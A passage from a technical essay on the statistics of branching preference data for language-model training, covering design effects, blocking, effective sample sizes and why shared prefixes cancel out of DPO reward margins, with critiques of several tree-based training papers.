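The ratio is about 49% for the tree of 83,000 unique tokens that flattens into 164,000, and it ranged from 28% to 89% in example trees from software-engineering agents. In the running example, the eight responses to a prompt contain 16 halves, of which ten are distinct, so the ratio is 1 − 10/16, or 37.5% (leaving out the prompt). The ratio helps predict how much computation the training software can save, but it can't serve as ρ because it doesn't depend on the scores.

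Attempts can have correlated outcomes even when they share no generated prefix. Bay and Yearick analysed mathematics attempts that models wrote from scratch, and the correctness of these attempts still had a correlation of about 0.5 across the benchmark. Continuations that share a long prefix can also differ in correctness. In an example from Fu and colleagues, three continuations of an identical 1,096-token prefix answer a question about where in Brooklyn a certain drummer grew up. One finds the right page and correctly answers Williamsburg, while the other two answer Brownsville and Park Slope. This single tree is not enough to estimate a correlation.

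### Pairs that share responses

The calculation for trees has so far counted responses. Pairing them adds another source of dependence, because each of a prompt's eight responses appears in seven of its 28 pairs.

Write s₁ to s₈ for the scores of the eight responses. These eight numbers determine all 28 differences. In fact, the seven differences that involve s₁ are enough to calculate the rest. For example,

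s₂ − s₃ = (s₁ − s₃) − (s₁ − s₂).

Only seven of the 28 differences are therefore linearly independent, and the other 21 follow by subtraction.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of a prompt's two first halves leads to better answers. Each half has four completions, which gives 16 pairs with one completion from each half. The completions are independent once the prompt and both halves are fixed, and for simplicity let each score have the same variance v. The difference between two scores then has variance 2v. Two differences that share a response have covariance v, so their correlation is 1/2, and two differences with no response in common are uncorrelated. Each pair shares a response with six others, three through each of its members. The design effect is therefore 1 + 6(1/2) = 4, so the 16 pairs estimate the average difference only as precisely as four independent pairs would.

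In this case, the average of all 16 differences equals the mean score of one half's completions minus the mean score of the other's. Matching each completion in one half with a different completion in the other gives four separate pairs with exactly the same average difference, so the remaining 12 pairs don't change the estimate.

The result is slightly different for win-or-lose labels, because they discard the size of each difference. If the two halves are equally good and there are no ties, the chance that one completion beats two particular completions of the other half is 1/3, compared with 1/4 if the two outcomes were independent. This gives a correlation of 1/3 between pairs that share a response, a design effect of 3, and an effective size of 5.3 pairs. The 12 extra labels add only about as much information as one more independent pair would add to the four separate ones.

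### Derived pairs and fresh judgments

If a judge scores each of the eight responses, or ranks them all at once, a program can produce all 28 pairwise labels without consulting the judge again. The pairs in UltraFeedback and in InstructGPT's training data arose this way. Such pairs can be a convenient training format, but they add no evidence beyond the scores or the ranking. There are 40,320 ways to rank eight responses, compared with about 268 million possible combinations of 28 unconstrained yes-or-no labels.

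The usual statistical model of rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses a property of this model: when K ranked responses are divided into pairs that share no responses, the outcomes of those pairs are independent. There are at most K/2 such pairs, rounded down, so a ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons but at most four that are independent in this way. The complete ranking is still more informative than any four of its comparisons, because it also gives the order of responses in different pairs.

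If the Plackett–Luce model is correct, training on all the derived pairs as though they were independent still gives sound reward estimates, but standard errors calculated under that assumption are unsound. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) considers both a model fitted to whole rankings and one fitted to all K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and identifies the second as the approach OpenAI took with InstructGPT. According to *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023), splitting the rankings discards the dependence between pairs and so makes the likelihood wrong. With unlimited data, however, the best fit to the pairs has the same parameters as the true ranking model.

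Judging each pair afresh adds information because it averages out the judge's errors. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) analyses the case where a person compares options two at a time and each answer equals the true difference plus independent noise. The comparisons can be represented as an electrical circuit in which each option is a point and each comparison is a one-ohm resistor between two points. The variance of the estimated difference between two options is then the noise variance multiplied by the resistance between their points. Adding a comparison never increases the resistance between any two points, so it never increases the variance of an estimate.

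If a judge compares one of eight responses with each of the other seven, the resistance is 1 for those seven pairs and 2 for the remaining 21, which are connected only through the common response. Comparing all 28 pairs reduces the resistance to 1/4 for every pair, which makes each estimated difference as precise as if the judge had compared only those two responses, four times. The 21 extra judgments are therefore well worth having if the judge is noisy.

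The 28 comparisons among the eight responses have two limits. Their errors must be independent, but a judge that misreads the prompt may repeat the mistake in all of them. Even perfect judging would only reveal the eight scores exactly. The responses would still come from two first halves and one prompt, so the design effect of 3.7 would remain when estimating the mean score over new prompts.

### Prefixes from 500 questions

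Noonan measured a design effect on data that resemble branching samples. The data come from work on process reward models, which estimate how likely a partial solution is to lead to a correct answer. They contain 25,028 rows from 500 questions, and each row has a solution prefix and an estimate of its chance of success. Some prefixes come from the same solution. Each question has 8 to 135 rows, with a mean of 50.1 and a size-biased mean of 61.3.

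The correlation between the scores of two prefixes from the same question was 0.599. But Noonan's interest was in cutoffs. Suppose that a developer chooses a score that about 89% of the sampled prefixes fall below. With a different sample of questions, the cutoff would change, and so would the share of all prefixes below it. The uncertainty in that share depends on whether prefixes from the same question tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff, and this correlation was 0.495. The formula gives a design effect of

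1 + (61.29 − 1) × 0.495 = 30.8,

and an effective sample size of 812. Using the correlation between the raw scores would have given a design effect of 37 and an effective size of about 670.

Noonan then checked the formula by resampling. Noonan drew 500 questions at random with replacement, kept all their rows, found the cutoff, and repeated this 4,000 times. The share below the cutoff had a standard deviation 4.46 times as large as when Noonan resampled individual rows. The formula had predicted a ratio of 5.55, the square root of 30.8. The resampling implies an effective size of about 1,300, which is well above 812 but only about a twentieth of the number of rows.

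The most likely explanation for the gap is that cluster sizes are related to scores. Questions with more rows tended to have lower scores (rank correlation −0.42), which violates the formula's assumption. When Noonan kept the same cluster sizes but simulated scores unrelated to them, the predicted and measured ratios agreed to within 2%. Restricting the real data to questions with 40 to 60 rows brought the two ratios within 5% of each other. Noonan doesn't think these checks prove that this relationship is the only cause.

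The relation between size and score also affects what the researcher is estimating. The share of prefixes below the same cutoff is 89.1% if every prefix has equal weight and 84.1% if every question does. A developer can't determine which of the two to use by adjusting the standard error.

The success estimates take only nine different values, and two thirds of them are zero, so many scores are tied. Noonan added a little random noise to each score to separate the ties, and the figure of 4.46 applies to those altered scores. With the original scores, resampling questions instead of rows increased the standard deviation by only 9%, because the cutoff could take only a few values and seldom moved. Neither 0.495 nor 30.8 applies to a preference dataset, because the rows are prefixes, not preference pairs. Subtracting one response's score from another's removes much of what the responses have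 in common, so the correlation between the resulting pairs could be much lower.

Noonan's paper makes the more general point that "a dataset does not have one effective sample size". In another experiment, Noonan drew samples of about 1,000 sentences by taking whole documents from a collection, and scored each sentence with a model that recognises names. For a cutoff at the median score, the 1,000 sentences carried as much information as about 217 independent ones. For a cutoff at the 95th percentile, they carried as much as about 621, because the correlation between sentences from the same document was weaker there (0.027, compared with 0.135 at the median). The correlation can also be close to zero for the scores themselves but clearly positive for whether they fall below a cutoff. On reading-comprehension questions grouped by paragraph, it was −0.003 for a model's scores and 0.064 for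 whether they fell below the 90th percentile.

The effective sample size depends on the population as well as on the quantity being estimated. The figure of 2,160 for the running example applies to the mean score over all the prompts that the researcher might have sampled. If the claim is only about the mean score on these 1,000 prompts, differences between prompts add no uncertainty. Siblings then have a correlation of 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, and responses with different first halves are uncorrelated. The design effect falls to 1 + 3(0.29) = 1.86, and the same 8,000 responses carry as much information as about 4,300 independent responses to those prompts.

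## When a shared prefix makes a comparison more precise

The strongest objection to the critique is that a preference pair is a comparison, and correlation can make a comparison more precise. A shoemaker who wants to know which of two soles lasts longer should give every child one of each, rather than give one sole to ten children and the other to ten different children. Some children run about more than others, but this wears down both of a child's soles about equally, so it cancels out when the soles are compared. Statisticians call this blocking. Two completions of the same first half share the quality of that half and the difficulty of the prompt, so comparing them shows more clearly which second half is better.

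### The variance of a difference

Let a and b be the scores of two responses, each with variance σ², and let ρ be their correlation. Then

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b) = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The covariance has a minus sign here, whereas in the variance of a sum or an average it has a plus sign. In the running example, prompts account for 30% of the variance in scores, first halves for 20% and completions for 50%. Setting σ² = 1 gives:

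| The two responses share | ρ | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and first half | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Prompt only | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 2.0 |

If each comparison comes from a different prompt, 1,000 comparisons between siblings give as precise an average as 2,000 comparisons between unrelated responses.

### Correlation within and between comparisons

Sampling from a single tree correlates the two sides of a comparison, which lowers the variance of that comparison. It also correlates separate comparisons, which raises the variance of their average.

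Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model choose likely words more often, leads to better second halves. The researcher generates 4,000 completions at each of two temperatures, using the 1,000 prompts and 2,000 first halves of the running example. If all 8,000 scores were independent, the difference between the two averages would have a variance of 1/4,000 + 1/4,000 = 0.0005. The actual variance depends on how the temperatures are assigned to the completions.

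| Assignment of temperatures | Variance of the difference | Relative to independent scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two completions of every first half at each temperature | 0.00025 | 0.5 |
| One first half of each prompt at each temperature | 0.00065 | 1.3 |
| 500 prompts at each temperature | 0.00185 | 3.7 |

In the first design, the effects of prompts and first halves both cancel, so only the completions add noise. In the second, prompt effects cancel but first-half effects don't. In the third, neither cancels, and the ratio of 3.7 equals the design effect for the mean score of all 8,000 responses. All three designs have the same correlations and number of completions, but the third would need more than seven times as many prompts to match the precision of the first.

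Medical statisticians have the same problem with trials that recruit patients from several hospitals. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) showed that correlation within a centre can either increase or reduce a trial's power, depending on how unevenly the two groups are spread over the centres. If each centre randomly divides its own patients between the groups, the design effect is 1 − ρ, the formula given in *Update on the General Practice Optimising Structured Monitoring to Improve Clinical Outcomes*, the analysis plan for a diabetes trial. With ρ = 0.5 for siblings, this formula gives the 0.5 in the first row of the table. The trial's planners didn't rely on this gain and calculated their sample size as if ρ were zero, because the correlation is hard to estimate in advance.

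These calculations assume that a lower temperature helps equally on every prompt. Suppose instead that the benefit has a variance of 0.25 across prompts. Pairing each low-temperature completion with a high-temperature sibling gives four differences per prompt, each with a variance of 1.0 + 0.25 = 1.25. The four differences share the prompt's benefit, so their correlation is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and their design effect is 1 + 3(0.2) = 1.6. The variance of the average over all 4,000 differences is then 1.25 × 1.6/4,000 = 0.0005, twice what it was when the benefit was constant. Blocking removes the variation in prompt difficulty but leaves this variation in benefit.

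### One dataset, two opposite corrections

Both effects appear in a study of how AI models with web search recommend professionals. For *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) wrote 120 prompts asking for an estate agent, car salesperson or insurance broker in a particular place, put each to four models five times, and recorded whether the answer named an individual. The 20 answers to each prompt had a correlation of 0.258. That makes the design effect 5.90, so the 2,400 answers estimate the overall naming rate about as precisely as 407 independent answers would.

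A similar correction applies when comparing estate agents (named in 35.4% of answers) with insurance brokers (9.1%), because each prompt asks about only one profession. It doesn't apply when comparing models, because all four answered every prompt. As Żatuchin notes, the prompts then act as blocks, and the usual design effect "would correct in the wrong direction". GPT-5.6 Sol named someone in 21.8% of its 600 answers and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9.3%. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 2.1 points. A design effect of 5.90 would raise it to 5.0, but blocking should bring it below 2.1 unless the gap varies a lot between prompts.

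Żatuchin shuffled the outcomes within each prompt 20,000 times, and differences between the models as large as the observed ones almost never arose (p < 0.0001). This test rejects only the hypothesis that the models behave alike on every one of these prompts. A claim about their average difference on new prompts also requires an estimate of how much the difference varies from prompt to prompt.

The study's comparison of languages shows that blocking helps little when there are few blocks. Nine English prompts had exact translations for the same city and profession. The models named someone in 36.7% of the 180 answers in English and 15.6% of the 180 in the local language. Treating the 360 answers as independent gives p = 0.000007, but a test on the nine paired differences gives p = 0.095. Matching the prompts removed differences between cities and professions, and repeating them made each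 paired difference more precise, but there were still only nine differences to test.

### When the shared prefix contains the error

Comparing siblings can't measure the quality of the text they share. Suppose a prompt asks how many pencils are left if someone buys 12 boxes of eight and gives away 20. One first half contains the error 12 × 8 = 86, and all four of its completions answer 66. An automatic check marks all four wrong, so they form no usable pairs. A judge that ranks responses by overall quality could still produce six pairs, but these would only teach the model which wrong response is better presented.

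The algebra gives the same result. Subtracting one sibling's score from another's cancels the effect of the shared first half, however bad it is, and leaves only the difference between completions. Adding more sibling pairs doesn't recover that effect. If one completion corrects the mistake and answers 76, sibling pairs can usefully teach the model to correct such errors, but not to avoid making them.

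Comparing responses with different first halves can help train a model to start its answers well. If the prompt's other first half correctly states that 12 × 8 = 96 and all its completions answer 76, each of the 16 pairs that cross between the halves favours the correct multiplication. A dataset restricted to siblings would contain none of these pairs. The variance is 1.0 for siblings and 1.4 for responses that share only a prompt, and the extra 0.4 comes from differences between first halves. Removing those differences reduces noise for someone studying completions, but it also removes information that is useful for training a model to start its answers well.

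Smaller differences are also harder to judge. If scores are normally distributed and the judge's error in comparing two responses has a variance of 1, the judge would pick the better response 75% of the time for siblings and 78% of the time for responses that share only a prompt. That loss in accuracy is modest, and a judge might make smaller errors on siblings because it has less text to compare.

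Reinforcement learning on trees has the same limit. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores each branch against the average of its siblings and passes that score back, with a discount, to the steps before the fork. If every sibling fails, all the relative scores are zero, so the earlier steps receive no credit or blame from that fork. Any blame for the shared text has to come from an earlier fork.

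*Z-1* (2026) deals with this problem in models that control robots. In the simpler version of its training method, all the attempts in a group are identical until one late branching point, and the training leaves out the part they share. The tree version adds earlier branching points, so the training can use more of the robot's approach to an object and leaves out only the opening that every attempt shares. However, the tree version uses smaller groups, so fewer of them may contain the differences in outcome that training needs.

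Sampling several completions of the same first half helps to evaluate it, provided there is another first half to compare it with. *Reason in Chains, Learn in Trees* (2026) proves that averaging over k completions of a partial answer divides the variance of its estimated value by k, assuming the completions are independent once the partial answer is fixed. In an experiment in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025), a model completed each of its lines of reasoning on mathematics problems four times. The variance of the rewards for a single line of reasoning averaged 38.5% of the maximum possible for a yes-or-no outcome, so one completion is a noisy guide to the quality of the reasoning before it. But averaging reduces only the noise from completions, not the variation between first halves.

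### A theory of why trees might help

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Generalization in RLHF* that tree-structured data make a reward model less uncertain. They model the dependence between responses as a network in which every possible response to a prompt is a point. A comparison link joins two responses that a judge has compared, and a similarity link joins two responses whose rewards the pretrained model already treats as related. Each link gives a noisy estimate of the difference between the two responses' rewards.

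Qiu and colleagues estimate the difference between two responses that nobody has compared by following a path of links from one to the other. In their example, if a person prefers praise of Python to praise of Java by about 10 points, and praise of Java to praise of C by about 5, that person should prefer praise of Python to praise of C by about 15. The variances of the links add along the path. They measure the reward model's uncertainty by the variance along the best path, averaged over all pairs of responses.

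The theory then compares two datasets with n comparisons each. In one, the model writes every response independently. In the other, the responses are the leaves of a tree with B large branches of B leaves each, and each comparison is between two leaves picked at random. The theory treats leaves on the same branch as similar and leaves on different branches as entirely dissimilar. A path through the tree therefore adds little variance when it moves between leaves on the same branch.

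This mechanism differs from blocking because the benefit comes from what a comparison of two leaves implies about their neighbours. The benefit would exist even if nobody compared siblings. Two random leaves come from the same branch only about one time in B, so nearly all the comparisons in the theory are between branches.

Qiu and colleagues state that trees reduce uncertainty by a factor of up to Θ(log n / log log n), where Θ means that the expression gives the rate of growth and leaves out constant factors. This is the most favourable limit of one case out of six. It requires responses to be very diverse and similarity links to remain noisy, as they would with limited data. The factor is then

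(log n)^(1−α) / log log n,

where α is between 0 and 1 and describes how fast the variance within a group of similar responses falls as the groups become smaller. The advertised factor is what this approaches as α goes to zero. For n = 20,000, and ignoring the unknown constants, it is about 4.3 near α = 0, 1.4 at α = 0.5 and 0.5 at α = 0.9. If the similarity links have almost no noise, independent responses do better, by a factor of (log n)^(2α/(2+α)). In the other four cases the two datasets are equivalent for large n.

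These factors compare upper limits on the uncertainty, and a lower upper limit doesn't guarantee lower uncertainty. The theory also assumes that:

- the trained reward model does about as well as ideal inference on the network;
- only the best path between two responses matters, so correlations through other paths can be ignored;
- possible responses vastly outnumber comparisons;
- all the comparisons concern one fixed prompt.

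The last assumption matters most for branching samples. Qiu and colleagues consider the extension to many prompts straightforward, but their bounds describe what happens as comparisons accumulate within one tree. In a dataset with 28 pairs from each of 1,000 prompts, variation between prompts limits precision, and the bounds don't include that variation.

They also tested the idea on conversation, school mathematics and dialogue summarisation. For each task, they built one dataset from binary trees and one from independent responses, each with about 20,000 pairs, and had GPT-4 choose the better response in each pair. They trained a reward model on each dataset, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4 compare the two resulting models on new prompts. The model from tree data won 74% of the comparisons on conversation, 63% on mathematics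 and 58% on summarisation, an average of 65%. It also solved 51% of the mathematics test problems, compared with 43% for the model from independent data.

These differences are sizeable, but the tree structure may not be the only cause. The sampling temperature for independent responses was 1.2. For trees it started at 1.4, fell with depth, and rose where a response was too similar to its sibling. Trees might therefore have produced more useful variety even without pairing responses that share an opening. GPT-4 was also given the shared prefix as context when it labelled tree pairs. Qiu and colleagues report a single win rate for each task, without estimating how much it would vary between training runs.

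### Tree search against independent sampling

Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024) ran a more closely controlled experiment in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*. They generated about 48,000 prompts, each with four to six constraints that a program can check. One prompt asks for a graduation speech with capitalised vowels, seven words in bold, exactly three exclamation marks, "today" as the first word of the sixth sentence, and a one-sentence summary at the end. A response's score is the share of constraints it satisfies, so the labels don't depend on a judge's opinion.

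For the independent data, Kim and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the tree data, they used the same model to run a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends the more promising partial responses and scores them by completing them several times. Each search went up to five levels deep, with four continuations per step and four completions of each continuation. They paired siblings from the trees and separate responses from the independent samples, using each response in at most one pair. They then trained the model with DPO for one pass over each dataset.

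In each comparison, the two datasets had the same number of pairs, the same number of unique prompts, and the same numbers of constraints satisfied by the chosen and rejected responses. A larger or more varied set of prompts therefore can't explain a difference in the results. The table shows the percentage of responses that satisfied every constraint on IFEval, a public test of instruction following. Before training, the model scored 71.71%.

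| Constraints per training prompt | Satisfied by chosen / rejected | Independent samples | Tree search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 / 1 | 79.24 | 79.48 | +0.24 |
| 4 | 3 / 0 | 80.06 | 79.39 | −0.67 |
| 5 | 5 / 2 | 76.32 | 76.59 | +0.27 |
| 5 | 4 / 1 | 78.95 | 78.63 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 4 / 2 | 78.86 | 79.68 | +0.82 |
| 4 | 3 / 1 | 80.06 | 79.94 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 5 / 3 | 76.25 | 76.47 | +0.22 |
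| 5 | 4 / 2 | 78.07 | 78.48 | +0.41 |
| 4 | 4 / 3 | 76.74 | 79.59 | +2.85 |
| 4 | 3 / 2 | 77.52 | 77.89 | +0.37 |
| 5 | 5 / 4 | 74.18 | 75.15 | +0.97 |
| 5 | 4 / 3 | 75.64 | 77.40 | +1.76 |
| 4 | 4 / 1–3 | 78.70 | 79.97 | +1.27 |
| 4 | 3–4 / 0–3 | 79.10 | 79.42 | +0.32 |
| 5 | 4 / 1–3 | 79.08 | 78.47 | −0.61 |
| 5 | 4–5 / 0–3 | 78.18 | 77.89 | −0.29 |

Tree data scored higher in 11 of the 16 comparisons, and its average advantage across all 16 was 0.47 points. With six constraints per training prompt, it scored higher in all eight comparisons, by an average of 0.63 points. Kim and colleagues also built harder tests, with four, five or six constraints per prompt. On each test, tree data scored higher in 14 of the same 16 comparisons, and the average gain was between 1.2 and 1.7 points. They call the improvement marginal but consistent, and doubt that it normally justifies the extra complexity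 of tree search. They also found tree data more stable. With four constraints per training prompt, IFEval scores ranged from 77.89 to 79.97 for tree data and from 76.74 to 80.06 for independent samples.

The pattern in the table is roughly what blocking should produce. On average, tree data did 0.12 points worse when the chosen response satisfied three more constraints than the rejected one, 0.33 points better when it satisfied two more, and 1.49 points better when it satisfied one more. Two independent responses that differ by one satisfied constraint also differ in almost every sentence, mostly in ways unrelated to that constraint. Siblings differ only after the fork, so the relevant difference should be easier to learn from. But this pattern is based on four comparisons per gap, and it doesn't hold for prompts with six constraints, where the gains were smallest for the narrowest gap tested.

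The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the shared prefix. Tree search steers towards promising partial responses, so its responses could be better training data for reasons unrelated to the prefix. The two datasets had the same number of prompts, but the prompts themselves may have differed. Tree search yielded more pairs with small gaps and independent sampling more with large ones, so different prompts may have passed the filter. A cleaner test would pair responses from one set of trees in two ways, with siblings and with responses from other branches.

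The 16 comparisons are also not independent. The eight with four constraints share one pool of about 16,000 prompts, and the eight with five share another. The rows with mixed gaps combine kinds of pairs that also appear in other rows. Every comparison starts from the same model and uses the same IFEval test prompts, so if tree search happened to suit those prompts or one of the pools, the measured gain would be higher in many rows at once. If results from the same pool had a correlation of 0.3, the 16 comparisons would give about as much information about the average gain as five independent ones.

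If the trials were independent, the IFEval count of 11 out of 16 would be weak evidence, because 16 fair coin flips produce 11 or more heads about 10% of the time. The 14 wins out of 16 on the harder tests would be much stronger evidence, because 14 or more heads would come up only 0.2% of the time, but that calculation assumes independence, which the trials lack. The three harder tests also aren't separate confirmations, because they evaluate the same 32 trained models.

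Scores for similar configurations also shift between the paper's experiments. With four constraints per prompt and independent pairs in which one response satisfied three constraints and the other none, the IFEval score was 80.06 in the comparison with tree search, 79.04 in an experiment on response quality and 79.70 in one on prompt difficulty. The datasets may have differed in size or in their prompts, so the shifts may not come only from variation between runs, but they are as large as most of the gains in the table. With five constraints and pairs in which the responses satisfied four and two, tree data scored 0.41 points higher than independent data in the matched comparison but 1.05 points lower in the experiment on prompt difficulty, which was not designed to match the two methods.

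## What shared prefixes do to reward margins

In the tree-search experiments, DPO learned about as well from sibling pairs as from pairs of separate responses, and sometimes slightly better, even though siblings share much of their text and DPO can learn only from the part that differs. That restriction follows from the formula for the reward margin.

### Why the prefix cancels

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Let aₜ be the log-probability of token t under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, write the DPO margin as

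m = β ( Σ aₜ⁺ − Σ aₜ⁻ ),

where the first sum runs over the tokens of the chosen response and the second over those of the rejected one. If both responses start with the same 100 tokens, the first 100 terms of the two sums are equal, because the token, the text before it and the two models are all the same. These terms subtract to zero however much training has changed them.

The prefix also drops out of the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model:

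∇loss = −β σ(−m) ( Σ ∇log π(yₜ⁺ | x, earlier tokens) − Σ ∇log π(yₜ⁻ | x, earlier tokens) ).

The terms for the shared tokens are again identical and subtract to zero. The multiplier σ(−m) depends only on the margin, which no longer contains the prefix. DPO on two siblings is therefore the same as DPO on their second halves, with the shared first half moved into the prompt. *BranPO* (2026), a paper on a training method for agents, uses this form to relate its updates to DPO. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives the same cancellation for models that extract structured records from text, where a right and a wrong output may differ in a single label.

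The model still has to process the prefix, because the probability of every later token depends on it, but it only needs to do so once per pair. Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, processed each prompt once for both responses, which left the log-probabilities unchanged and made training 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast.

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, trained models on pairs from reasoning trees and set the loss terms of the shared prefix to zero, to focus training on the parts that differ. This mask is redundant in DPO, where those terms already cancel. Their scores still changed when they added it: from 48.6 to 51.0 on the MATH benchmark, from 8.6 to 12.6 on a planning task, and from 78.9 to 77.2 on following English instructions. By then their loss also included a supervised term, which raises the probability of every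 token in the chosen response, so the prefix does not cancel there. Either the mask removed the prefix from the supervised term too, or the changes are mostly variation between training runs.

Other changes to the loss can also break the cancellation. SimPO, a relative of DPO, uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. Suppose two responses share their first 150 tokens, and the chosen one has 200 tokens and the rejected one 250. Each shared token has a weight of 1/200 in the chosen response's average and 1/250 in the rejected response's, so the rejected response cancels only four fifths of the chosen response's effect on the prefix. Training then makes the prefix more probable merely because the chosen response is shorter, and would make it less probable if the labels were reversed.

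Identical words after the fork don't cancel either, because different text precedes them. Saini and colleagues found that in a widely used dataset of human preferences, 69 common token types, such as "the" and the comma, make up 55% of all response tokens and 86% of the tokens shared by the two responses in a pair. These shared tokens still affect the margin wherever they come after the fork. In the structured records that Fodeh and colleagues studied, about 13% to 20% of the tokens determine whether the output is correct. Much of the rest is brackets and field names, and part of each update can go to them even though both outputs contain them.

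The probability of a shared prefix can change during training even when its gradient term is zero. The model uses the same parameters for all its predictions, so, as Saini and colleagues point out, tokens that contribute nothing to the loss can still become more or less probable as a side effect. DPO on sibling pairs has no term to correct this drift. It also does nothing directly for a correct first half that the model is unlikely to write. Fodeh and colleagues address this by adding a term that raises the probability of any chosen token, shared or not, on which the model's confidence is below a threshold.

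### How many tokens can move the margin

Training starts with the model equal to the reference model, so every aₜ and every margin is zero, whether the responses are siblings or unrelated. But a shared prefix reduces the number of tokens that can change the margin.

With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires the two sums to differ by 10 nats (units of natural logarithm). If two 200-token responses have nothing in common, all 400 tokens can contribute, and each token's log-probability has to move by 0.025 nats on average, which changes its probability by about 2.5%. If the responses share their first 150 tokens, only the last 50 tokens of each can contribute, so the average move has to be 0.1 nats, or about 10%.

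The margin would also grow more slowly at first. If every token responded equally to training and none affected the others, one step would raise the margin four times as much with 400 free tokens as with 100.

Real tokens contribute unequally to the margin, and a few can supply all of it. Suppose that at the fork, the reference model gives the right next word a probability of 0.01 and the wrong one 0.5. If training changes these to 0.9 and 0.002, the right word's log-probability rises by 4.5 nats and the wrong one's falls by 5.5. The total is 10 nats, so the margin reaches 1 even if no other token changes.

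How much a shared opening matters therefore depends on where in a response the preference signal lies, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compared a DPO model with its reference model at each position and found that their predictions differed most over the early tokens, which a shared prefix would remove from the comparison. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked the margin while training a model on mathematics with a variant of DPO. The margin arose mainly in the middle and later parts of the responses at first, then moved earlier, and by late training was concentrated near the end. If the final steps matter most, as they might in mathematics, two responses can share a long opening without losing much of the margin.

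### A separate reward model

In a separate reward model, the prefix is part of the input to both rewards, and nothing cancels algebraically. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, used a simple design in which a fixed language model reads the prompt and response and turns them into a vector h, and training adjusts only a vector of weights w. The margin is then

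m = w · (h⁺ − h⁻).

This reward has no separate term for each token, so the number of differing tokens doesn't limit the margin as it does in DPO. One changed digit could produce a large margin if it changes h a lot. Two nearly identical responses may well have similar vectors and therefore a small margin, but that depends on the language model.

The prefix would cancel out of the reward margin if the reward were the quality of the first half plus the quality of the second, but usually the two halves interact. In the earlier example about pencils, one first half contains the error 12 × 8 = 86. "Wait, 12 × 8 is 96" is a good way to continue that first half but a pointless way to continue the correct one. A reward model can't distinguish these cases without the prefix.

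### Tree Preference Optimization's remedy for small margins

Someone who says that tree data distort reward margins could mean any of several effects. A margin may be small because the two responses share most of their text. It may be large because the same responses appear in many pairs, or because someone picked the most extreme responses to compare.

Liao and colleagues were worried about small margins. They argued that responses from a tree share many steps, that this lowers the margin between them, and that a low margin may prevent the model from discerning what makes one response better. Their method, Tree Preference Optimization (TPO), includes an "adaptive step reward" meant to correct this. It matches the first step of one response with the first step of the other, the second with the second, and so on. It then multiplies each step's contribution to the margin by

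1 + cosine similarity,

where the similarity compares the meanings of the two steps and equals 1 if they are identical.

Identical steps therefore get the highest possible weight, 2. But if two responses share a step and everything before it, that step contributes zero to the margin whatever its weight, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. The weights can affect only the steps after the fork, where they favour pairs of steps that are similar in meaning but not identical in context. Matching steps by position also assumes that both responses have the same number of steps. If one response splits a calculation into two steps, the method compares each of its later steps with the wrong counterpart.

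The weights work partly by enlarging the margin. If every pair of steps after the fork had a similarity of 0.8, each would get a weight of 1.8, which is equivalent to raising β from 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, to 0.9. There is little reason to expect a larger β to help, because when Liao and colleagues varied β for one of their models, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 54.43 at β = 0.5, 54.89 at 0.1 and 55.14 at 0.01. Any benefit of the adaptive step reward probably comes from weighting some steps more than others.

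That benefit was small. Removing the adaptive step reward lowered the average by 0.43 points for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 0.25 points for DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, and the paper's significance test supports the difference. Removing TPO's other component, which learns from a ranked list of responses instead of single pairs, lowered the average by 2.44 and 1.20 points, so most of TPO's advantage has little to do with shared steps.

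Liao and colleagues also show how the margins developed in two examples. In one, three responses evaluate an expression with complex numbers. The first and second use the right order of operations but different wording, while the third is worded like the first but adds before multiplying. Without the adaptive step reward, the margin between the first and third was small. With it, the margin between the first and second was small instead, as desired. The weights are larger for similar steps, so they can't produce this result directly, and it must come from how the model responded to training. The margins in this example are also only loosely tied to correctness, because the two supposedly correct responses both calculate (5 + 3i)(5 − 3i) as 16, when it is 34.

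### When the same response appears in many pairs

Repeating responses across pairs has the opposite effect and makes some margins grow faster. Suppose a judge ranks eight responses to a prompt and a developer trains on all 28 pairs. At the start every margin is zero, so every pair has the same weight, σ(0) = 1/2. Each pair pushes the log-probability of its chosen response up by one unit and that of its rejected response down by one. The best response is chosen in all seven of its pairs. The second-best is chosen in six and rejected in one, for a net push of 5. From best to worst, the net pushes are

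7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5, −7.

Only one of the 28 pairs compares the best response with the worst, but their margin grows by 7 + 7 = 14 units, compared with 2 units from training on that pair alone. The margin between neighbours in the ranking grows by 2 units, the same as from a single pair. The average growth over all 28 pairs is 6 units, so reusing responses across pairs triples the initial growth of the average margin in one pass through the data, assuming that training on one response doesn't affect the others. If all 28 labels come from a single ranking, the margins grow more without any additional judgments.

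The effect weakens as training proceeds. By the time the margin between the best and worst responses reaches 2, the weight on that pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12.

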